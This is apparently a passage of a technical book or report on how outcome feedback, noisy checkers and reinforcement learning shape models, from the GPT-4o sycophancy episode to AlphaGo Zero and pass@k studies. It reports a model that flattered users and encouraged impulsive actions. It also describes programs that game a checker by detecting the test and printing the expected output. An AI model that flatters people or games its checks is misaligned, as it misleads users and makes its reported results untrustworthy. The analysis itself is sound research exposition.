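User ratings are another convenient proxy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

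OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

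OpenAI had plenty of ratings to draw on. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same period, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also says that OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Averaging does not remove a preference for agreement that many users share, just as it does not remove a bias that all the loan officers share.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new version. They seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This was weak evidence that the update was sound, because the test measured much the same approval as the new reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results, a decision it now calls "the wrong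 call".

This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it reports no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the update's other changes, such as its use of memory and fresher data. The update moved the model away from its earlier behaviour, so the failure isn't status-quo bias, but it does show that feedback can greatly change a learner without correcting it.

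### Learning that settles in the wrong place

Neither the health-care algorithm nor the GPT-4o update looked like a failure by its own measures. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Stable but Wrong*. They call a learner "stable but wrong" if its training proceeds normally or settles while its result stays systematically away from an independently defined objective.

Their mathematical argument starts with the ordinary rule for adjusting a model's settings, θ, and adds a persistent bias, b:

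new θ = old θ − η (∇L(θ) + b)

L(θ) is the penalty the developer wants to minimise, ∇L(θ) is its slope, and η sets the size of each step. Without the bias, learning settles at the correct answer, where the slope is zero, but the bias shifts that point to where the slope equals −b.

In the hospital example, let θ be the predicted recovery rate and let the true penalty be ½(θ − 50)², which has slope θ − 50. If the surgeons' generosity contributes a bias of −5, the updates stop at θ = 55. They shrink as they approach 55, just as they would if they were approaching 50, so someone watching only the training process could not tell that they were heading for the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues prove the result for penalties with a single smooth valley. Large neural networks have more complicated penalties, so the proof shows that the problem can occur, but not how such networks usually behave.

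Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with chest X-rays, which can be taken from front to back or from back to front. They selected real images so that, in the training and validation data, every patient with an enlarged heart had the front-to-back view and every healthy patient had the other. They left the diagnosis labels unchanged. The model reached 97.9% accuracy on the validation images, but on 53 test images that reversed the pairing, its accuracy fell to 39.6%, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently learned to recognise the view more than the disease. Testing on the validation images could not detect this because they had the same pairing as the training images.

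In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained systems normally and then distorted the training signal in a controlled way. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they used school mathematics problems and multiplied the correct answer by 1.25 in every training problem that mentioned percentages, ratios or fractions. They left the other problems unchanged.

| Steps of distorted training | Training loss | Accuracy on affected problem types | Accuracy on other problems |
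|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 67% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 11% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 6% | 68% |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 6% | 70% |

The training loss fell almost to zero while the model learned to give wrong answers. In a second version, the researchers used the model's own answers to decide whether to train it next on the correct or the distorted solution. Accuracy on the affected problems fell from 67% to 13%, and the training loss again declined.

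The image experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. During the distorted stage, every training picture of a car had a faint square in one corner. The network came to rely on the square. After 20 or more passes through this data, its accuracy on unmarked cars was about 30 points lower than before, even though its training loss kept falling.

In a reinforcement learning experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to move forward, then subtracted one point from every reward. The robot's true score fell by between 30% and 42%, although training showed no visible breakdown. An episode ends when the robot falls, so subtracting a point at each step probably made staying upright less rewarding.

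Not every persistent distortion did harm. In another CIFAR-10 test, the researchers repeatedly took the pictures the network was least certain about and replaced their labels with the network's own guesses. Accuracy on cars stayed above 90%, perhaps because many of those guesses were right.

Zhang and colleagues chose strong distortions to see their effects, so the experiments do not measure how often real systems end up in this state. The experiments are good evidence that a falling training loss does not prove that a model is correct.

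### Evidence aimed at the error

More training can correct these models, but the choice of examples matters. Zhang and colleagues simulated a program that runs experiments to find the best combination of five ingredients. After 332 measurements, the program favored a broad region, A, over a narrow and remote one, B, although B had the higher average value (0.73 against 0.67). This happened in 19 of 20 runs, and the researchers used those 19 to compare ways of correcting the error.

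| New measurements | Runs corrected by random measurements | Runs corrected by measurements near B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

The researchers repeated the test in a second simulated world, where the program had the same history but A really was better. None of the new measurements changed the program's correct ranking there. However, the measurements near B corrected one specific mistake without improving the program's predictions elsewhere.

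For the second test, Zhang and colleagues used the network that had learned to associate a faint square with cars. Adding the square to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a network without the distorted training. They then trained it further on a mixture of unmarked cars and marked pictures of other things, all correctly labelled. Control networks were trained on the same pictures without the squares.

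| Extra pictures | Reduction with marked pictures | Reduction with unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | 8.8 points |
| 50 | 23.4 points | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 27.7 points | 7.8 points |

The reductions are in the share of predictions that the square changed. Adding more marked pictures helped, but 200 unmarked pictures worked no better than 10. In the networks that saw 50 extra marked pictures, accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, though some dependence on the square remained.

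This remedy works only if somebody already suspects the error and has an independent source of truth, as Zhang and colleagues state. They knew that B was better and had put the squares there themselves. A lender can make some loans to self-employed applicants if it suspects its officers of underrating them, but otherwise it has no reason to choose those loans over others. A lender with no such suspicion could check some cases at random, as a later section discusses, but a small random sample can easily miss a rare kind of case, as the ten random measurements did.

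### The cost of random errors

Feedback can also measure the right thing but record it inaccurately. Suppose a clerk enters the opposite of the true result in a share r of cases, chosen at random. If the true success rate is p, the recorded rate is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

If a fraction r of the recorded outcomes are wrong at random, the difference between two options is multiplied by 1 − 2r. Suppose a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one for 50%, a true difference of 10 points. With random errors in 10% of the records, the rates become 58% and 50%. The new treatment still looks better, but by only 8 points.

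The random variation between patients stays about the same, so a smaller difference is harder to detect. The chance error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so detecting a difference 1 − 2r times as large with the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many cases.

| Records with random errors | Difference that remains | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
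| None | 10 points | 1 times |
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 4 points | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2 points | 25 times |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

A developer with plenty of cheap feedback can often tolerate a 10% error rate in it. At 40%, the developer needs far more feedback to correct the learner. Above 50%, the worse treatment looks better in the records.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Hopper when they corrupted another part of its training. For each action, reinforcement learning estimates whether the result was better or worse than expected. The researchers reversed a random share of these estimates for Hopper and for a two-legged robot called Walker. The table gives the changes in true score for three lengths of training.

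| Estimates reversed | Average signal left | Hopper's score | Walker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% of the original | −21% to +1% | +5.5% to +14.5% |
| 50% | none | −84% to −53% | −44% to −10% |
| 70% | reversed | −98% to −89% | −98% to −50% |

With 30% of the estimates reversed, the signal still pointed the right way on average, and the robots got only somewhat worse or even improved. With 50% reversed, the updates were mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues describe all these reversals as bias, but judging by the formula, only reversing 70% seems to have consistently pushed the robots in the wrong direction.

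Random errors cause bias when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off. In the lending example, the clerks' mistakes can push a good group's recorded repayment rate below break-even, and more records would not raise it. The lender will then refuse the group unless it knows the error rate and uses it to calculate the true repayment rate.

### Errors that favour one answer

Many language models now learn from verifiable rewards, which are automatic checks of a result, such as comparing the model's answer with a known one. The next section deals with what this training does to a model's abilities. The checks themselves make mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by two separate error rates, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and the chance that it rejects a correct one. If these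 chances are f and m, a method with a true success rate p appears to succeed at the rate

f + (1 − f − m)p

If a checker makes errors at the same rate for every method, the better method still scores higher. Suppose a familiar method is right 50% of the time and an unfamiliar one 60%. A checker whose only error is to reject 20% of each method's correct answers would record success rates of 40% and 48%.

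But one-sided errors often fall on particular kinds of answer. Suppose the familiar method is right 50% of the time and the unfamiliar one 60%. The checker might accept every correct answer from the familiar method but reject 30% of those from the unfamiliar one because their form is different. The recorded rates would then be 50% and 42%, so training would favour the familiar method, and more answers would only make the mistaken ranking look more certain. Such errors add to the bias term in mean squared error, which makes them worse than equally frequent errors that fall at random in both directions.

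Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing wrong labels on CIFAR-10 at the same error rate. When they changed the labels of a random half of the car pictures, the networks still recognised 92% to 94% of cars. "Car" probably remained the most common label for such pictures. In the second test, they again changed labels with a probability of 50%, but chose the wrong label based on the network's current prediction. If the network was right, they used the wrong class it rated most likely, and if it was wrong, they used the class it had predicted. Average accuracy on cars ended between 23% and 50%, with large differences between runs.

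Reinforcement learning can make a checker's mistakes more common. Suppose a checker accepts one wrong program in 100, and one of those it wrongly accepts detects the test and prints the expected output. Each reward makes the model more likely to write that kind of program again. By the end of training, the checker's error rate may therefore be far higher than the one a developer measured beforehand. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn against training too hard on imperfect evaluators.

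A developer who knows how often a checker accepts wrong answers (f) and rejects correct ones (m) can correct the reward by subtracting f and dividing by 1 − f − m. This restores the right average reward for both correct and wrong answers, but it also magnifies the noise. Cai and colleagues tested two corrections based on a checker's error rates. Both improved training, whether the errors were artificial or came from real checkers, and one was more stable when errors were frequent. The team also added an appeals step to estimate, during training, how often the checker was rejecting correct answers.

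These corrections use average error rates. If the checker rejects unfamiliar correct answers more often than familiar ones, a single average will correct the familiar answers too much and the unfamiliar ones too little. The developer would have to notice the difference and estimate a separate rate for each kind.

### Slow feedback and human intuition

Psychologists have asked similar questions about people. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that people's confidence is a poor guide to the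 accuracy of their intuition.

Kahneman and Klein call a regular environment one of high validity, which is different from outcome validity. A loan application may predict short-run default very well even if short-run default is a poor measure of long-run profit, as it was at the British lender.

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful and experience leads to good judgment, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing, late or misleading. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who felt patients' tongues for signs of typhoid without washing his hands between patients. Many of them developed typhoid, as he had predicted, because he had infected them. His feedback was frequent and correctly recorded, so more practice could only have strengthened his confidence.

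A computer program also needs a regular environment and valid feedback, but delay affects it differently. A program can store a decision and learn from it years later, when a person may have forgotten why they made it. Delay mainly limits how many results the program can use. A lender whose loans run for three years can complete only three rounds of learning in a decade if it waits for the full results before changing its policy, while a program that writes code can receive thousands of test results in a day.

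Delay can also reduce validity. By the time three-year loans are due, interest rates and employment may have changed, and the results will come from borrowers in an earlier economy. A lender could learn sooner by using missed payments in the first six months, but those are only a proxy for whether the loan is repaid.

### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasting questions are a good test of whether slow, real-world outcomes can improve a language model. A typical question is whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by a certain date. Events determine the answer, and the model's forecast usually doesn't influence them.

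Researchers often score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance q and the model predicts p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected score is lowest when p = q. For an event with a 70% chance, a prediction of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a prediction of 90% scores 0.25. Expected log loss is also lowest when the prediction matches the rate of the label, which is why the lender's model reproduced the officers' approval rate. When the labels are events instead of officers' decisions, the best prediction is the rate at which those events happen.

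Open-ended questions, such as those that ask for a name, need a different score. One evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) asks the model for an answer and the probability p that the answer is right. The score is −(1 − p)² for a correct answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected score is again highest when p = q, where it equals q² − 1. A model therefore does best by choosing the most likely answer and reporting its true confidence.

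Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the rewards from forecasting questions as sparse and delayed. Developers can avoid much of the wait by using questions that resolved after the model's original training data ended. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides environments that replay past events and tests models on 230 held-out events. The model can search a stored collection of documents but does not receive the outcomes or prediction-market probabilities.

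Testing a model on past events is fair only if the model has no access to the outcomes. The answer may appear in its training text or in an article edited after the event, and the model can then score well by reproducing it. Xu et al. recommend documenting data sources and also testing models on questions that were still open during training.

The reported gains are fairly consistent. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier work by Turtel and colleagues improved Brier scores by 5% to 10% by training on outcomes. That would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. *Future-as-Label* (2026) tested its trained model on 500 synthetic questions about later events and 293 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It reports that the model's forecasts were more accurate and better calibrated than those produced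 by prompting a model or combining several of its answers, even compared with much larger models. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rewards that all make reporting honest probabilities the best strategy. On 965 held-out questions, every trained version had a better Brier score and better calibration than the base model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training on the log score gave the best log score and calibration. The versions generated different amounts of text during training, so the choice of reward may not explain all the differences between them.

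Too much training on the same outcomes can undo the benefit. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that models may start to give predictions close to 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data. One likely reason is that each past question has a single known result. A model that memorises this result can minimise its penalty by being certain, but the same certainty is unjustified on new questions. Developers can limit this by stopping training early.

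The number of questions can also exaggerate the amount of evidence, because the n in the error formula counts independent cases and many forecasting questions depend on the same election, war or recession. If the results of 1,000 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is about as noisy as the average of 10 independent results, and adding ten thousand more questions about the same events would barely reduce the noise.

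Better forecasts also don't prove that training has reduced status-quo bias. A model might have predicted too much change before training and improved by predicting less. To test for the bias, researchers could compare a model's errors on events that broke with the past with its errors on events that continued it, using questions chosen without regard to their outcomes.

Outcomes correct a forecaster only on the kinds of questions that resolve soon enough to learn from. Xu et al. describe one system that trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news stories, but nobody has yet tested it with real money or in expert tournaments. A model that learns from events over the next few months receives no feedback on its ten-year forecasts, and it will take ten years to check directly whether its skill carries over to them.

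## Continued training on outcomes: how far it moves a language model

Forecasting questions can take years to resolve, but a computer can finish a game of Go in minutes, and the rules determine the winner. A Go program can therefore learn from millions of complete and accurate outcomes within days, which makes Go a good test of how far outcome feedback can move a learner away from past practice.

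### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go. Its early versions began by training on thousands of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none (DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned by playing against itself.

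AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the moves that the search preferred and the winner of the game. The better network guides a better search in the next round. Apart from a small term that limits the size of the network's weights, the training penalty is

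(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each possible move, π is the search's probability and p is the network's. The second term is the same log loss that led the lender's model to copy its officers, but it does not tie AlphaGo Zero to human practice because the labels come from the program's own search.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert moves. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set, a record at the time, and was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting what professionals would play. Yet AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training, so choosing the network that agreed more with experts would have meant choosing the weaker player.

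After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but started from human games. It also used some hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain the whole difference.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences from human play. At one stage, the one it played most was common among professionals, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. Exploration probably helped, because the program adds random noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search and so sometimes tries moves that the network rates poorly.

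### Training on automatic checks

Few tasks have an undisputed winner and a perfect simulator. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests come fairly close, and developers use them to train language models on verifiable rewards. A common method works as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
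3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average attempts less likely.

This is a group-relative update. The size of the push on each attempt, which researchers call its advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Push on each correct attempt | Push on each wrong attempt |
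|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A single correct answer among 15 failures gets a large positive advantage, so the method can favour an unusual solution over a familiar mistake. But the model has to produce that solution first. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.001, a group of 16 attempts contains one only 1.6% of the time. In nearly all groups, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the checker. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

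A language model trained on outcomes sees rewards only for the answers it tries, which is a version of the selective-labels problem. Developers can encourage it to try more varied answers. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) did this by generating attempts at a high temperature. It also skipped groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, which saves computation but leaves the hardest problems unsolved.

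The reward also usually arrives only at the end of an attempt. Pan and colleagues call such a signal sparse, because it doesn't identify which of perhaps thousands of words made the answer right. Training reinforces a pointless step in a successful attempt as much as the step that solved the problem. The checkers also make mistakes, as the previous section described.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

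Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model, partly to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. A number β sets its strength. Suppose the model can give one of two answers. The better one has a probability of p₀ in the base model and earns a reward that is higher by Δ. Training looks for the new probability p that maximises

Δp − β [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

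The expression in brackets, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the base model. Setting the slope to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(Δ/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(Δ/β). With more than two answers, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). The table shows the result for a better answer that starts at a probability of 1% and has a reward advantage of 1.

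| β | Odds multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Even with perfect feedback, the model keeps giving the worse answer 97% of the time if the penalty is strong, but nearly always gives the better answer if the penalty is weak. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever β is. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but an answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance will almost never appear in a group of 16 attempts, so training has almost no opportunity to reinforce it.

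The formula also preserves habits that don't affect the reward. One example is the model whose training text favoured one software library over its rival by 70% to 30%. If programs written with either library pass the tests, both get the same reward, and the best policy under the penalty keeps the 70:30 split. If the rival is better for users in a way the tests miss, such as being easier to maintain, the status-quo bias remains.

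NVIDIA's researchers set β to only 0.0001, so by this formula almost any reward advantage would outweigh the base model's preferences. They still found that the penalty eventually dominated training, so they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. Each replacement lets the model move further. With β at 1, a better answer that starts at 1% would reach 3% after one full round of training, 7% after two and 17% after three.

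Even without a penalty, the base model influences training through the answers it makes likely. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method 30% of the time and by an equally correct but unfamiliar method 1% of the time. In a group of 16 answers, about five will use the familiar method on average, and 85% of groups will have none that use the unfamiliar one. The familiar method therefore gets most of the reinforcement and can displace the unfamiliar one.

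Xu, Yao and colleagues (*AGPO*, 2026) try to prevent this by relying more on lowering the probability of wrong answers. The probability removed from wrong answers then spreads over everything else. If the failures in this example disappeared and the two methods kept their ratio, the unfamiliar method would rise from 1% to about 3%. Xu and colleagues also reinforce correct answers less when they are already common. They report that their training method improved both first-try accuracy and the share of problems solved within many attempts on five mathematics benchmarks.

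### Reliability and coverage

Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities. Some argue that it mostly produces "sharpening", in which a model more reliably gives answers it could already give occasionally.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

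pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

To estimate it, researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, the estimated pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 roughly indicates how many problems it can solve at all. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

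Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

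| Training steps | Pass@1 on test problems | Pass@256 on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in first-try accuracy came in the first 150 steps, with little loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised first-try accuracy by about three points but lowered coverage by more than four.

The trained models solved few problems that the base models did not. On a 30-question mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 questions given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

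Guessing alone probably doesn't explain how the base model solves the hardest questions when given hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it got right in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

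A model can gain coverage by learning from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The trained version had higher coverage at every number of attempts.

They also suggest why language differs from Go. Language allows so many possible texts that a model starting from random output would almost never earn a reward. The base model makes learning possible by steering attempts towards sensible text. But most attempts that differ greatly from its usual output are nonsense and fail, so training pushes the model back towards that output.

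In their tests, adding a penalty for moving away from the base model (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but reduced coverage, making pass@128 much lower. Training with groups of 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 improved the trained model's coverage a little, but the base model still overtook it.

### Gains from poor feedback

Some gains have little to do with what the reward measures. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and, separately, with random ones, which contain no information about which answers are right. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by about 29 points with correct rewards and about 21 points with random ones. Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to a detail of the update rule that favours outputs the model was already likely to produce. The model already tended to reason in computer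 code, which improved its accuracy, and training strengthened this tendency. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

A rise in test scores after training is weak evidence that the model learned from the outcomes. Researchers can compare it with the change in scores after training on random rewards, preferably in more than one model family.

A model can also score higher by learning to format its answers correctly. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a strict grade, which required a correct answer in the right format, and a lenient grade, which ignored the format. A short period of training greatly improved the strict grade but changed the lenient one much less.

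Du and colleagues then looked inside the model for patterns of activity that training had strengthened. Most had to do with layout, such as the breaks between steps. Adding these patterns to the original model raised its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the level reached by training (17.5%). But after 2,000 further training steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting can't explain.

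They also took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. This is good evidence of sharpening on easy problems, but little evidence about problems the untrained model almost never solves.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, through 13 stages of training. Its first-try accuracy on grade-school arithmetic rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The researchers also planted errors in the model's working and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifier's performance hardly changed during training, so training did not seem to give the model a clearer internal representation of arithmetic mistakes.

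They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, but their evidence is weaker than their title suggests. They first measured the model after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so they have no baseline from before this training. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues found a decline, but the difference is about three of the 128 problems.

### Building new solutions from old steps

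Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what it could do before. *ProRL* (2025), also from NVIDIA, argues that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that its base model never solves, however many times it tries. *Scaling Up RL* reports average first-try gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles after long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems. Sharpening also produces first-try gains, so these gains alone can't settle the dispute.

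Researchers can more easily tell whether a solution is new when they control everything the model has seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on an invented game of rewriting strings of letters. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model first learned to apply single rules. It then had to shrink a long string to one target letter, and was rewarded only if the final letter was right.

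The model could write only a limited amount, and on harder problems a solution that used one rule at a time was too long to fit. It needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" by combining the two rules. Before reinforcement learning, the model made 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. All 32,768 attempts failed, so its average success rate was probably below 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

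Shortcuts that combined steps overtook single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the change. Whether they appeared also depended on how the earlier training had organised the single rules.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The model trained this way improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. To see why, consider a hypothetical case in which 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and six of the failures. Imitating the successes teaches the model to use the shortcut. A group-relative update also learns from the failures. It reinforces the shortcut once, with a weight of 1.73, and penalizes it six times, with a weight of 0.58 each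 time, so on balance the shortcut becomes less likely.

The main result held for Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with 4 billion parameters, on simplifying logical circuits. After training, it could find short valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

Small improvements in single steps can also add up to a large change. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and errors are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. At that rate, there is a 73% chance that 128 sampled attempts all fail. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

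Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single calculations in four invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five calculations. Success rates on these longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. After training, the models could solve problems they had almost never solved before. Some individual skills got worse, however, because training maximises the average reward and can make a model worse at one kind of problem while making it better at another.

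Cai and colleagues used a teacher to help models solve problems beyond the base model's reach. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. The teacher wrote worked solutions for 20 of these, and the model trained on them before undergoing reinforcement learning. The researchers did this three times with each of five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. As with the targeted measurements in the previous section, a few well-chosen examples made a large difference. But because the teacher supplied new information, the result doesn't show what a model can discover from rewards alone.

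Part of the dispute is over definitions, such as whether a model that solves a problem once in 400 attempts counts as able to solve it. For status-quo bias, the change in probability matters more than the label, because a better answer whose probability rises from 0.24% to 17% has become a practical option. The loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found also matters, because the answers that disappear are often rare ones, and a later developer might need one of them.

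### From small models to leading systems

The models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Leading commercial systems are probably much larger, and their developers can train them for longer and on more varied tasks.

Experiments on small models can still disprove a general claim. The letter-rewriting experiment shows that rewarding the final answer can be enough for a model to develop strategies it had almost never used. Yue and colleagues show that a higher first-try score does not guarantee wider coverage. We can't tell from either finding how often the same thing happens in leading systems.

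Model size could change the results in either direction. A stronger base model finds rare correct answers more often, so fewer of its groups of sampled answers provide no training signal. But it may already know so much that most of its improvement comes from sharpening. The type of training also matters. Yue and colleagues studied models that answer once and then receive a grade, and they suggest that models that act, see the result and try again might discover more. Learning from a stronger model is harder for the largest models because, as Xu and colleagues note, there is often no stronger model to learn from.

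Outsiders usually can't test how far reinforcement learning moves a language model. They would need to compare the same model before and after the training, and the companies with the strongest systems rarely release the earlier version.

### What solved mathematical problems add

Language models have also helped to solve open mathematical problems. A correct solution is stronger evidence of novelty than a test score, because the model can't have copied the finished answer from its training text unless an overlooked paper contained it. A formal proof checker or a direct calculation can often confirm the result, so the outcome has high validity.

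Such a success does not show that reinforcement learning supplied the ability. In *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023), Romera-Paredes and colleagues raised the size of the largest known set in one case of a problem about sets of points from 496 to 512. They did not train their language model further. The model wrote many short programs, a checker scored them, and the system gave the best ones back to the model as starting points, so that selection by the checker took the search beyond past practice.

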